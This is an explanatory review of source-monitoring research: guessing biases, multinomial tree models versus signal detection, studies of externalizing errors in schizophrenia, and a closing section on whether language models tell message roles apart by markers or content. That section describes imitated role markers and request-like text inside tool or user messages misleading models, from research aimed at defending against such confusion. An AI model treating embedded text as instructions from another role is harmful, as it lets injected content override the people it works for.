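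If expectations only fill gaps in memory, they should matter less when memory is good. Sherman and Bessenoff report this pattern in *Stereotypes as Source-Monitoring Cues* (1999). Their participants wrongly attributed stereotypical behaviour to a person more often than behaviour that went against the stereotype, but only when the original source was hard to determine and something had impaired their recollection.

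The timing of expectations also affects how often people confuse speakers. In *Schematic knowledge changes what judgments of learning predict*, people who knew two speakers' occupations before hearing them made fewer misattributions than people who found out afterwards. One possible reason is that listeners who already know a speaker is a lawyer can notice at the time that a medical remark is odd coming from him, while those who find out later have only the expectation to rely on.

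The number of speakers also affects people's guesses about who said what. In a group of four, about three-quarters of the ideas come from other people, so it is sensible to guess that someone else said a given idea. Hollins and colleagues describe experiments from 1997 in which people who had contributed a larger share of the ideas claimed more of others' ideas and attributed fewer of their own to others. Such guessing may explain some of the externalizing bias in group experiments, though not errors in pairs who contributed equally.

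Guessing of this kind happens even when each statement comes with a written label. In *Source memory for advertisements*, Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020) showed 122 students 80 claims about invented brands. Half were labelled "Advertisement" on a red background, and half carried the name of an independent testing foundation on a blue one. The students rated each claim's credibility from −3 to +3. Claims that sounded plausible averaged 0.66 when labelled as advertisements and 1.37 when attributed to the foundation. After spending about ten minutes remembering strings of digits, the students rated the claims again without the labels. The averages were then 0.64 for the advertisements and 0.91 for the foundation's claims.

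The students then had to say where each claim they recognized had come from. When they had forgotten a claim's label, as they often had, they were more likely to attribute the claim to advertising if it was implausible. That might often be correct in everyday life, but in this study an implausible claim was just as likely to have come from the foundation, because Bell and colleagues had assigned the labels at random.

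## How can memory for a source be separated from guessing?

A count of correct answers about a source includes correct guesses as well as answers people remembered. Suppose a woman and a partner take turns naming fruits. A week later she recognizes all 20 of her own words and all 20 of her partner's, but does not remember who said which. If she answers "my partner" every time, she gets all of her partner's words right and all of her own wrong. A researcher who looked only at the partner's words would conclude that she remembered the sources perfectly.

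Averaging her two scores gives 50 percent, which is what guessing would produce. *Does sleep benefit source memory?* (2024) describes two common averages of this kind: the share of all studied items that people attribute to the right source, and the share of recognized items that they attribute correctly, averaged over the two sources. Both mix memory with guessing. If someone remembers half the sources and guesses the rest, she scores about 75 percent. If she also remembers her partner's contributions better than her own, her average depends on which way she guesses.

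Riefer, Hu and Batchelder argued in *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring* (1994) that several guessing tendencies can interact and make source-monitoring data hard to interpret. One of their examples was the generation effect, people's better memory for words they produced themselves.

### A tree of memories and guesses

Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, proposed a family of statistical models that estimate memory and guessing separately. Each model is a multinomial processing tree, which lays out the steps that could lead to each answer and gives each step a probability. Researchers can't observe the steps, but they can estimate the probabilities from how often people give each answer.

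In Batchelder and Riefer's original model, people can recognize old items but have to guess about new ones. In 1996 Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published the two-high-threshold model, a version in which people can also recognize that an item is new. *Adaptive memory* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used and best-validated models of its type in cognitive psychology.

"Threshold" means that a memory either settles the question or gives no help at all. "High" means that memory never misleads: a person can take a new word for an old one, or name the wrong source, only by guessing. The model has five kinds of probability:

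- *D*: she detects the item, meaning that she recognizes an old one as old or a new one as new.
- *d*: she remembers the source of an old item that she has detected.
- *a*: she guesses "self" for an item that she has detected but whose source she doesn't remember.
- *b*: she guesses that an item she has not detected is old.
- *g*: she guesses "self" for an undetected item that she has guessed is old.

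The table follows one of her own words through the tree, with *D* = 0.8, *d* = 0.5, *a* = *g* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.3.

| What happens | Answer | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the word, remembers the source | "self" | *Dd* | 0.400 |
| Detects the word, forgets the source, guesses "self" | "self" | *D*(1 − *d*)*a* | 0.160 |
| Detects the word, forgets the source, guesses "partner" | "partner" | *D*(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) | 0.240 |
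| Misses the word, guesses "old", then "self" | "self" | (1 − *D*)*bg* | 0.024 |
| Misses the word, guesses "old", then "partner" | "partner" | (1 − *D*)*b*(1 − *g*) | 0.036 |
| Misses the word, guesses "new" | "new" | (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*) | 0.140 |

Three of these paths end in "self", so the probability that she correctly claims one of her own words is their sum:

*P*("self" | own word) = *Dd* + *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg* = 0.584

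For her partner's words, remembering the source leads to the answer "partner", so only the two guessing paths end in "self". New words have no source to remember. Working through all three kinds of word gives these answers:

| | "self" | "partner" | "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own words | 58.4% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Her partner's words | 18.4% | 67.6% | 14.0% |
| New words | 2.4% | 3.6% | 94.0% |

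She attributes 27.6 percent of her own words to her partner and claims 18.4 percent of her partner's words as her own. She therefore makes externalizing errors one and a half times as often as internalizing errors, although she remembers both sources equally well. The difference comes entirely from *a* and *g*. If she guessed "self" half the time, both rates would be 23 percent. In these terms, the "it had to be you" effect consists of low values of *a* and *g*.

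### Working back from the answers

Researchers have to work backwards from the answers to the probabilities, but the full model has too many unknowns for this. Heck, Arnold and Arnold (2017) explain in *TreeBUGS* that it allows a different *D* for each source and for new items, and a different *d* for each source. With *a*, *b* and *g*, that makes eight unknowns. The answers provide nine percentages, but the three in each row add up to 100, so only six are free to vary. Researchers therefore usually assume that all three values of *D* are equal, both values of *d* are equal, and *a* equals *g*, which leaves four unknowns.

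With these assumptions, simple arithmetic recovers the values in the example. The woman calls 14 percent of old words new and 6 percent of new words old. She makes these mistakes only with words she has not detected, and the two rates add up to the share of words she does not detect, so 1 − *D* is 0.20 and *D* is 0.8. She guesses "old" for 6 of every 20 undetected words, so *b* is 0.3. When she calls a new word old, she claims it as her own 40 percent of the time, so *g* and *a* are both 0.4. She answers "self" for 58.4 percent of her own words and 18.4 percent of her partner's. Guessing adds the same amount to both figures, so the difference of 40 points is *D* × *d*, and *d* is 0.5.

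The new words are essential because they show how she guesses when she has nothing to remember. Real answers vary by chance, so researchers use software to find the values that make the observed answers most likely.

The result depends on the assumptions. Suppose that she guesses evenly about words she has detected (*a* = 0.5), still guesses "self" 40 percent of the time about the rest, and remembers the source of 40 percent of her own detected words and 60 percent of her partner's. These values produce exactly the same nine percentages, so her answers alone cannot show whether she has equal memory and a guessing bias or unequal memory and almost no guessing bias. Assuming that *a* equals *g* leads to the first conclusion.

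That assumption is convenient but may be wrong. A person might reason that a word she remembers clearly is probably her own and that one that seems only vaguely familiar is probably someone else's, which would make *a* higher than *g*.

*Adaptive memory* contains a real table of this kind. People judged how useful some words were for surviving in the grasslands and others for moving to a foreign country. In one group, participants later attributed 23 percent of the "moving" words to the survival task, but only 11 percent of the "survival" words to the moving task. This looks like the asymmetry in the example, but when participants called a new word old, they chose the two tasks about equally often (7 and 8 percent of new words). If they also guessed evenly about words they had detected, the asymmetry must come from better memory for the source of the survival words.

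### Testing the assumptions

When the answers provide more free percentages than there are unknowns, researchers can check whether the model fits. They compare the number of times people gave each answer with the number the fitted model predicts:

*G*² = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed ÷ predicted)

*G*² is zero if the model's predicted counts match the observed counts perfectly, and it grows as they diverge. Researchers usually reject a model if a value that large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

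Symeonidou, Lee and Kuhlmann (2026) used this test in *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory*, which reports an experiment with 67 people. Participants rated words shown on top of nine pictures: three lakes, three car races and three piles of garbage. They later saw the same words mixed with new ones, and for each word they chose the picture it had appeared on or answered "new". Because someone might remember a lake without remembering which lake, the researchers added a branch for partial source memory. They estimated the model's 24 unknowns from 90 free percentages. *G*² was 82.00, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 9 percent of the time, so they kept the model.

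They then tested their main question in the same way, by forcing *d* to be equal for pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. The fit became much worse (*G*² rose by 40.10), so memory for the exact picture differed. It was best for the lakes and worst for the car races.

A good fit does not confirm each assumption separately, because two sets of values can fit equally well, as in the example. The assumptions also need support from the design of the experiment. Symeonidou and colleagues, for instance, chose pictures within each category that were similarly pleasant and arousing, which made it reasonable to give them the same *d*.

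Correcting for guessing can change which sources people seem to remember better. Schaper, Bayen and Hey (2022), in *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring*, review experiments in which people learn that certain objects were in a bathroom or a kitchen. People who forget the source tend to guess the room that suits the object. After correction for guessing, source memory is typically better for surprising pairs, such as shampoo in a kitchen, than for expected ones, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. Raw scores can show the opposite. If people remember 50 percent of surprising sources and 40 percent of expected ones, and guess the expected source 70 percent of the time when they forget, they will be right about 65 percent of the surprising pairs and 82 percent of the expected ones.

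### Differences between people

Researchers traditionally added up all participants' answers before fitting the model, which meant treating everyone as if they had the same memory and guessed in the same way. Heck and colleagues tested this assumption for an experiment with a doctor and a lawyer as the sources, and found that participants differed far more than expected by chance.

Ignoring differences between participants can distort the estimates. Suppose half the participants detect 90 percent of the words and remember the source of 90 percent of those, while the other half detect 30 percent and remember the source of 10 percent of those. The average *d* is 0.5, but pooling everyone's answers gives an estimate of 0.7, because the people with good memories contribute most of the detected words.

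Fitting the model to each person separately avoids this, but one person seldom gives enough answers for reliable estimates. Hierarchical models are a compromise in which each participant has her own values of *D*, *d* and the guessing probabilities, but these values are assumed to follow a common distribution across the group. This moves the estimates for a participant with few or erratic answers towards the group average. One version treats the probabilities as independent of each other. Another, the latent-trait model, allows them to be correlated, as they would be if people who recognize more words also remember more sources.

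These models are usually Bayesian, so researchers must state how plausible they consider different values before seeing the data. Sarafoglou, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, found that a popular default setting makes extreme values too plausible. The latent-trait model converts probabilities to a scale without limits, and the default allows people to vary widely on that scale. When the values are converted back to probabilities, most lie near 0 or 1. The default therefore implies that a typical participant remembers almost every source or almost none, and almost always guesses the same way. Sarafoglou and colleagues recommend more realistic settings. For example, if both sources were equally common, people probably guess each about equally often.

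### Remembering what one wrote with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, used a hierarchical tree model to study whether people remember which of their ideas and sentences came from a chatbot. They asked 184 people for five ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so some of the participants' own ideas ended up in the chatbot's words, and some of the chatbot's ideas ended up in the participants' words.

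About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording. Zindulka and colleagues fitted one tree to the answers about ideas and another to the answers about wording.

| Estimated probability | Ideas | Sentences |
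|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an old item | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Remembering the source of a recognized item | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Guessing "with AI" if the source is forgotten | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Calling a new item old | 0.29 | 0.29 |

When participants had forgotten the source, they tended to claim ideas as their own but attribute sentences to the chatbot. They also remembered the source of sentences better, perhaps because the test showed them the sentences but not the original ideas. Some of this apparent memory may be inference from writing style, which 58 percent mentioned using as a clue. The tree's parameter *d* does not separate memory from such inference, because anything that helps people tell the sources apart raises it. Zindulka and colleagues reply that in other studies people were barely better than chance at spotting AI-written text. But those people were not judging sentences they might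 have written themselves, and one's own style may be easier to recognize.

The trees reproduced the average answers closely but not how different answers varied together. One reason may be that they used a single guessing probability for all ideas, whether or not the chatbot had also helped with the sentence. Participants correctly attributed 79 percent of the chatbot's ideas when it had helped with the sentence, but only 38 percent when they had written the sentence themselves, probably because they assumed that the idea and the sentence had the same source.

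Zindulka and colleagues also left out the branch of the standard tree in which someone fails to detect an old sentence but guesses that it is old. Participants called 29 percent of new sentences old, so if they guessed the same way about old sentences, some of the 86 percent they recognized were lucky guesses. Applying the arithmetic from the fruit example to these averages gives a *D* of about 0.57. The estimates of source memory then rise to about 0.59 for ideas and 0.94 for sentences. These figures are rough, because the calculation ignores differences between people and assumes that old and new sentences are equally easy to detect. Source memory is still better for sentences than for ideas, but the estimates depend heavily on which tree is used.

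### All or nothing, or a matter of degree?

Many psychologists doubt that memory for a source is all or nothing. In *Comments on Batchelder and Riefer's multinomial model for source monitoring* (1994), Kinchla objected that the model conflicted with a large body of data on recognition memory, and suggested models based on statistical decision theory instead.

Signal detection theory is the best-known approach of this kind. It treats a memory as a graded amount of evidence for one source over another. A woman's own words provide more evidence for "self" on average than her partner's do, but the two ranges overlap. She answers "self" when the evidence exceeds a level called her criterion. If she tends to answer "my partner", her criterion is high, and some of her own words fall below it. This approach is close to the source monitoring framework, in which people weigh a memory's features, while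 a model in which people either find the source or don't is closer to Anderson and Bower's list markers.

Researchers measure memory in this theory by *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"), a different quantity from *d*:

*d*′ = *z*(share of own words called "self") − *z*(share of partner's words called "self")

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. In the fruit example, the woman answers "self" for 67.9 percent of her own words that she calls old and 21.4 percent of her partner's. These proportions convert to 0.47 and −0.79, so *d*′, the difference between them, is 1.26. Her criterion lies slightly towards "partner". Both theories can therefore describe her as having some memory for the source and a tendency to answer "partner".

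The threshold model and signal detection theory make different predictions if the participant's memory stays the same but she becomes much readier to claim words as her own. Suppose she now answers "self" for 42.8 percent of her partner's words. The threshold model predicts that she will also claim 89.3 percent of her own, because the extra guessing raises both percentages by the same amount. Signal detection theory predicts 85.9 percent. Detecting a difference that small takes a lot of data.

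Confidence ratings can provide more information. *Graded expression of source memory revealed by analysis of gaze direction* (2017) describes a typical experiment in which people heard words in a male or female voice and later rated each word on a seven-point scale from "very sure female" to "very sure male". A graded model fitted their ratings. The 2017 study also found signs of graded memory in where its own participants looked.

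If people either remember the source or guess, they should rarely be very sure of a wrong answer. In *Spatial Memory Activity Distributions Indicate the Hippocampus Operates in a Continuous Manner* (2016), people who had to remember whether an item had been on the left or the right were sometimes very sure of wrong answers, and the researchers concluded that memory is graded. But people can also be confident about guesses, which weakens this evidence. In a study by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had written their own sentence about a chatbot's idea were usually wrong about where the idea came from, yet their average confidence was 80 out of 100. The 2016 study also compared how well the remember-or-guess model and the graded model fitted the whole pattern of ratings, and neither fitted adequately.

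Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994), in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, replied to Kinchla that their model was a good approximation for measuring memory, a more modest claim than that memory has thresholds. The best support for their claim comes from *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory*, which reports five experiments in which researchers deliberately changed people's response biases. In a good measure, such a change should affect the estimate of bias but not the estimate of memory. The researchers concluded that the two-high-threshold model was at least as valid in this respect as a signal detection model.

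Both sides may be partly right. *Compensation of Trial-to-Trial Latency Jitter Reveals the Parietal Retrieval Success Effect* (2019), a study of brain activity in older adults, found that retrieval of a source sometimes failed completely and varied in strength when it succeeded. People may also differ from one another. *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables* (2024) fitted both kinds of model to judgments of whether items were old or new, and the same kind fitted best in every analysis for only 23 of 47 people.

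The choice between *d* and *d*′ matters most when researchers compare groups that guess differently, such as patients and healthy people or two language models. If the threshold model is correct and the woman in the example raises *a* and *g* from 0.4 to 0.8, her *d* stays at 0.5 but her *d*′ rises from 1.26 to 1.42. A researcher who used only *d*′ would wrongly report that her memory had improved. If memory is graded, a researcher who used only *d* could make a similar mistake. Analyzing the answers both ways shows whether a difference between groups depends on the choice of measure.

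## Do people with schizophrenia attribute their own words to others?

About 1 percent of people have schizophrenia, a psychiatric illness that causes many of them to hear voices when nobody is speaking. Some people with bipolar disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder also hear voices, as do about 1 percent of healthy people. According to one influential explanation, the voice is the person's own inner speech. For example, someone might silently form the words "don't trust him", not recognize them as their own, and so experience them as someone else talking.

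If this is right, a hallucinated voice is an externalizing error. People who hear voices might then make the same kind of error in a memory experiment, reporting that somebody else spoke a word they had spoken themselves. Many studies have found that patients do this somewhat more often than other people, but several recent studies have not.

### Said, heard or new?

Researchers usually test the idea with a say-or-hear task. In *Continuities and Discontinuities in the Cognitive Mechanisms Associated With Clinical and Nonclinical* (Moseley, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2022), participants spoke some words aloud and listened to an equal number through headphones, with 3.5 seconds for each word. They then saw these words mixed with new ones and pressed a button to indicate whether they had said the word, had heard it or thought it was new. The most important error for the hypothesis is judging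 a word "heard" after saying it.

Other versions have people imagine words instead of saying them, or come up with the words themselves. In 1991 Bentall, Baker and Havers ran one of the first such studies with patients. They tested 38 patients, 22 of whom had hallucinations, and 22 healthy people. They reported that the patients with hallucinations were more likely to attribute their own answers to the experimenter.

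In 1997, Seal, Crowe and Cheung suggested that people with hallucinations might do worse on source-monitoring tests because of differences in verbal intelligence and verbal memory. Two years later, Keefe, Arnold, Bayen and Harvey used a multinomial model to account for guessing in patients' answers, and still reported source-monitoring deficits.

### What the meta-analyses found

Waters, Woodward and colleagues (2012), in the meta-analysis *Self-recognition deficits in schizophrenia patients with auditory hallucinations*, combined 23 studies that compared patients with healthy people, with 1,370 participants in total. The patients were worse at recognizing what they had said or done. Nine further comparisons, with 315 participants, showed that patients with auditory hallucinations had more difficulty with this than patients without them. They were no worse at recognizing new items, so the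 problem did not seem to be poor memory in general. Reviewers at NeuRA, an Australian research institute, rated the evidence for this pattern as moderate to high quality in *Metacognition* (2022).

Brookwell, Bentall and Varese (2013), in *Externalizing biases and hallucinations in source-monitoring, self-monitoring and signal detection studies*, compared 240 patients who hallucinated with 249 who did not. They found moderate to large differences, and the result for source-monitoring tasks was robust. But the patients came from 15 studies, averaging about 16 patients per group. Small studies often miss real differences, and those that find one tend to overestimate it. If journals prefer positive results, a meta-analysis of published studies will overestimate it too.

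The largest of these reviews, *Understanding Source Monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis* (Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues, 2022), covers 44 studies with 1,566 patients and 1,175 healthy people. Psychosis is a broader category than schizophrenia, but most of the studies included only people with schizophrenia. Across all measures, patients did worse by an average of 0.458 standard deviations, a moderate difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would do better than a randomly chosen healthy person about 37 percent of the time.

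Damiani and colleagues also separated the errors by type. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, and a positive number means the group named first made more errors.

| Type of error | Patients compared with healthy people | Patients with hallucinations compared with patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Own item attributed to an outside source (externalizing) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Outside item attributed to oneself (internalizing) | 0.37 | 0.17 |
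| Confusing two outside sources | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Confusing two of one's own acts | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Patients made more errors of every type than healthy people did, so this comparison is little evidence that patients are especially prone to externalize. The support for the hypothesis comes from comparing the two groups of patients, where the only statistically reliable difference was in externalizing errors.

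That support is weaker than it may sound. Ten studies in the patient comparison measured externalizing errors and seven measured internalizing errors, so a difference in externalizing errors was easier to detect. The 95 percent confidence intervals (0.17 to 0.65 for externalizing errors and −0.05 to 0.39 for internalizing ones) overlap considerably, and the data do not establish that hallucinations are more strongly associated with one error than the other. There were also signs of publication bias, though correcting for it only reduced the externalizing difference from 0.41 to 0.37. Across the 22 studies that reported how many patients hallucinated, the difference between patients and healthy people was not larger when a larger share of the patients hallucinated.

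### Studies that found no difference

Moseley and colleagues gave the say-or-hear task to 31 people with psychosis who had heard voices at least once a week over the previous month, and to 33 people of similar age who did not hear voices. They expected the patients to mistake more of their own words for words they had heard. The patients made 8.7 of these errors on average and the comparison group made 10.5. The difference was not reliable, and a Bayesian test favoured no difference by about nine to one. The groups also did about equally well at identifying sources overall.

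The researchers planned for a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, and a study this size would often miss one of 0.4. But low statistical power doesn't explain the result well, because the patients made fewer errors, the opposite of what was predicted. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95 percent interval that extends only about 0.1 standard deviations in the predicted direction.

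These patients did do worse on another task, reporting speech in 41 percent of noise bursts that contained none, compared with 25 percent in the comparison group. However, they were all in their first nine months with an early-intervention service, and Moseley and colleagues suggest that source-monitoring biases might appear only in people who have been ill for longer. The researchers also tested 26 people with no psychiatric diagnosis who regularly heard voices they regarded as spiritual, and they made no more externalizing errors than a comparison group either.

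In *Is it inside my head?* (Fivel, Lavandier and colleagues, 2026), 23 patients with schizophrenia and 24 healthy people listened to 12 words and imagined hearing 12 others. The patients were not reliably more likely than the healthy people to judge that they had heard a word they had only imagined. But they were worse at identifying the imagined words, which suggests that when they got one wrong, they mostly mistook it for a new word.

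The study mainly examined sound externalization (hearing a sound as coming from outside one's head), which is different from an externalizing error. Through headphones, participants heard cries, laughs and other vocal sounds that the researchers had processed to seem either inside or outside the head. Patients made more mistakes than healthy people in both directions. They placed 22 percent of the "inside" sounds outside, compared with 14 percent for healthy people, and only 71 percent of the most realistic "outside" sounds outside, compared with 92 percent. The study found no relationship between these mistakes and performance on the memory task, but it had so few participants that it could have missed a modest one.

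Other researchers have looked for the effect in healthy people. Many psychologists think hallucinations lie on a continuum, from occasionally hearing one's name when no one has called it to the persistent voices of psychosis. If so, healthy people who report more of these experiences should make more externalizing errors. Larøi and colleagues found this among students in 2004, but the result has not replicated well since.

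*Testing continuum models of psychosis* screened 677 people for proneness to hallucinations with questions such as whether they had ever heard a person's voice and then found that no one was there. In the first experiment, 25 high scorers and 22 low scorers had to remember whether they or the experimenter had read a word pair aloud. The high scorers were right 93 percent of the time and the low scorers 92 percent. Both groups had about the same externalizing bias, a tendency to attribute their own words to someone else. In a second experiment, 124 people had to remember whether they had said words aloud or silently, and their accuracy was not reliably related to their proneness to hallucinations.

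*Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* reports the strongest negative result. The researchers registered their predictions, then tested 1,394 people at 11 sites and online. They compared the number of imagined words each person judged they had heard with the number of unusual perceptions that person reported on a 32-item questionnaire. The correlation was 0.02, and the sample was large enough to rule out a correlation of even 0.1. Earlier studies had led the researchers to expect at least 0.26. People who reported more unusual perceptions did hear speech more often in noise that contained none, as the patients of Moseley and colleagues did, but the correlation was small (0.14).

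This result is good evidence that the hypothesis does not hold for mild or occasional experiences in the general population, but it is less direct evidence about patients. Fifty participants scored at least as high as the average person with psychosis, but a high questionnaire score does not mean that someone is ill, and frequent, distressing voices may have a different cause. The researchers also caution that many of the patient studies were small, that their methods varied and that few had been repeated exactly.

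### Three explanations for the extra errors

If a group of patients judges more of its own words "heard", the patients may remember their own acts less well. They may instead remember them normally but tend to answer "heard" when unsure, or they may have poor memory in general and so make more errors of every kind.

These explanations can look similar in the multinomial tree from the fruit example. Suppose a comparison group recognizes 80 percent of old words, remembers the source of half of those, and guesses "said" and "heard" equally often. The other rows each change one thing. People with weaker memory for their own acts remember the source of only 30 percent of the said words they recognize. People with a guessing bias choose "heard" for 70 percent of their guesses about source. People with generally poor memory recognize 60 percent of old words and remember the source of 20 percent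 of those.

| | Said words called "heard" | Heard words called "said" | New words called "heard" | New words called "said" | Old words called "new" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 23% | 23% | 3% | 3% | 14% |
| Weaker memory for own acts | 31% | 23% | 3% | 3% | 14% |
| Bias towards guessing "heard" | 32% | 14% | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| Generally poor memory | 30% | 30% | 6% | 6% | 28% |

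If a study reports only the first column, readers cannot tell these explanations apart. Moseley and colleagues corrected for guessing using the number of new words each person called "heard". This helps, but poor memory in general raises that number too, so researchers also need to know how many new words people called "said". They also need to test many new words, because with only 20, an error rate of 3 percent is less than one error per person.

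Results from patients do not match any single row. Damiani and colleagues found that patients' accuracy was 0.73 standard deviations below healthy people's for items they had produced themselves, and 0.45 below for items from outside. This suggests that patients have a general difficulty with sources and a particular difficulty with their own acts. A general difficulty combined with a bias towards answering "heard" could also produce this gap, but that bias should have kept internalizing errors down, and patients made nearly as many extra internalizing errors as externalizing ones. Fivel and colleagues' patients had trouble only with the imagined words, which also fits weaker memory for one's own acts.

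There is little evidence on response bias. In *The noise in our brain*, Damiani, Cavicchioli and colleagues (2023) found only seven studies that had used signal detection measures. Patients were reliably worse at distinguishing sources, by 0.65 standard deviations. The estimated difference in response bias was almost as large (0.59) but not statistically reliable, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out such a bias in patients.

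Researchers can also separate the explanations by giving the same people several tasks. If someone has to remember whether she said a word or only thought it, poor memory for her own acts can affect her answer, but a tendency to attribute things to others cannot, because both sources are her own. If she has to remember which of two other people said a word, only a general difficulty should matter. Doing badly on the say-or-hear task but normally on the other two would be the best evidence for a specific externalizing bias. Damiani and colleagues noted in 2022 that very few studies had directly compared the different kinds of source monitoring.

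### Medication and severity of illness

Most patients in these studies take antipsychotic medication, and the healthy people they are compared with do not. If the medication slows people down or affects their memory, it could produce some of the difference between the groups. Average doses in the studies that Damiani and colleagues reviewed also varied widely, from the equivalent of about 250 milligrams of chlorpromazine, an early antipsychotic, to more than 1,100 milligrams. Fewer than half of the studies reported a dose.

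Comparing patients with and without hallucinations makes the groups more alike, since both usually take medication. But people with persistent voices may take more of it, have been ill for longer, or have more severe other symptoms. Any of these differences, rather than the voices, could explain an excess of externalizing errors. Severity is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since only 7 of 19 studies found that people with more severe symptoms did worse at source monitoring. Fivel and colleagues still suggest it as a reason for their negative result, because their patients had milder symptoms than those in some earlier studies and 7 of the 23 had no hallucinations.

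Differences in general ability can also make comparisons of source memory misleading. In Moseley and colleagues' study, the patients scored lower than the comparison group on tests of verbal and nonverbal reasoning but remembered sources just as well. More than 60 percent of the studies in the 2022 meta-analysis matched patients and healthy people for IQ and still found a difference. Matching for IQ does not guarantee equal verbal memory, so it only partly answers Seal, Crowe and Cheung's objection.

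Studying healthy people who are prone to hallucinations avoids the problem of medication, but their hallucinations are usually rare and brief, and may not have the same cause as a patient's. A stronger design would be to test the same patients while they hear voices and again after the voices have stopped, keeping medication as constant as their care allows.

### From a memory test to a voice

A say-or-hear task tests memory of something that happened minutes earlier, whereas a hallucinated voice seems to come from someone else as it occurs. The psychologist Chris Frith proposed that such experiences result from failing to monitor one's own actions and thoughts as they happen. To test this more directly, researchers alter a person's voice while she speaks and play it back to her immediately. *External misattribution of internal thoughts and proneness to auditory hallucinations* describes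 studies in which people with hallucinations were more likely to mistake their own altered voice for someone else's. But a 2007 study of 41 patients and 52 healthy people failed to replicate a difference in this kind of monitoring, and Brookwell and colleagues found no reliable effect across such studies, possibly because there were so few.

A person could also hear voices even though her source monitoring works normally. If her inner speech activates the hearing regions of her brain unusually strongly, it may have as much sensory detail as a real voice. If she treats vivid detail as a sign of an outside source, as most people do, she would mistake her inner speech for someone else's voice. She might still have no trouble remembering which words she had said aloud on a laboratory test.

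Imagining words should be closer to inner speech than speaking them. In line with this, Damiani and colleagues found in 2022 that patients differed more from healthy people in errors about imagined items (0.69 standard deviations) than in errors about items they had spoken or acted out (0.38). The difference between patients with and without hallucinations was 0.49 for imagined items, but only three studies had measured it. Fivel and colleagues and the study of 1,394 people also used imagined words, and neither found that hallucinations were associated with more externalizing errors.

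## Do language models tell sources apart by role markers or by content?

People in a say-or-hear task can rely only on memory to judge whether they said a word. A language model could instead go back to the last genuine opening marker and read the role word after it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models use a less reliable method, combining the markers with content cues (the style and meaning of the text) and often relying on the content when the two disagree.

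### Why training may not teach the simple rule

Edelman and colleagues describe three rules a model could use to decide whether the last message came from the user or from a tool. It could judge by the message's wording. It could use the latest role word that follows anything resembling an opening marker, even an imitation made of ordinary tokens. Or it could accept only genuine markers. The table shows when each rule gives the right answer.

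| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Wording typical of another role | Imitated markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Anything that looks like a marker | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Genuine markers only | right | right | right | right |

All three rules work in ordinary conversations, so a model trained on such conversations can predict its training text very well with any of the three.

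To make this precise, Edelman and colleagues designed a small network that can follow any of the three rules, depending on its weights. To judge by wording, it gives each word a score:

score = ln(frequency in user messages ÷ frequency in tool messages)

If "please" is four times as common in user messages, it scores about +1.39, and a word four times as common in tool messages scores −1.39. The network averages the scores of nearby words and answers "user" if the result is positive. It can also mix this content score with the role word, which counts as +1 for "user" and −1 for "tool". In simplified form:

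total = (1 − *w*) × (content score) + *w* × (role word)

Suppose a tool message contains a passage that reads like a request, with a content score of 0.8. If *w* is 0.3, the total is 0.26 and the network wrongly classifies the passage as "user". If *w* is 0.7, the total is −0.46 and the network correctly classifies it as "tool". Both versions classify an ordinary tool message, with a content score of −0.8, as "tool", so nobody could tell them apart from ordinary conversations.

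Another weight determines how much an imitated marker counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a genuine one). If the training text contains no imitated markers, changing this weight does not affect anything the network computes, so nothing in training pushes it toward 0.

This network shows only what is possible, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that real models learn shortcuts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 2,300 examples. In each one, the system message set a task, such as classifying a question, and the user message contained the text to work on. That text could also be read as a request, which the model had to learn not to follow.

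The training seemed to work, but when Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output hardly changed. It had learned which kinds of task to carry out, regardless of which message they came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem, but the model still used another shortcut and treated text near the start of the context as the system's. In one test, its accuracy fell from 100 percent to below 50 percent when a few general sentences came before the task in the system message. Meaningless filler had a similar effect, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position. The researchers suggest that a few marker tokens between long messages may be too weak a signal, so models learn to use whatever else predicts the role.

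### Reading the role from a model's activations

Ye and colleagues examined what happens inside a model when a text's style doesn't match its role markers. They applied the probes described earlier, which could learn only the effect of the markers, to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The model's format gives its reasoning a separate role from its replies to the user. The reasoning in this conversation is easy to recognize, with notes such as "Must keep it a few sentences, maybe bullet points."

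The researchers ran the whole conversation through the model once with the correct markers, once with no markers, and once with everything inside a single user message. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to each text's original role.

| Text | Correct markers | No markers | All marked as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
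| Model's replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the role markers barely changed the probe's results, which suggests that reasoning-like style shifts the model's activations in much the same direction as the reasoning marker does. When all the text was marked as the user's, the probe still assigned the reasoning only a 2 percent probability of being user text. This resembles an internalizing error in people.

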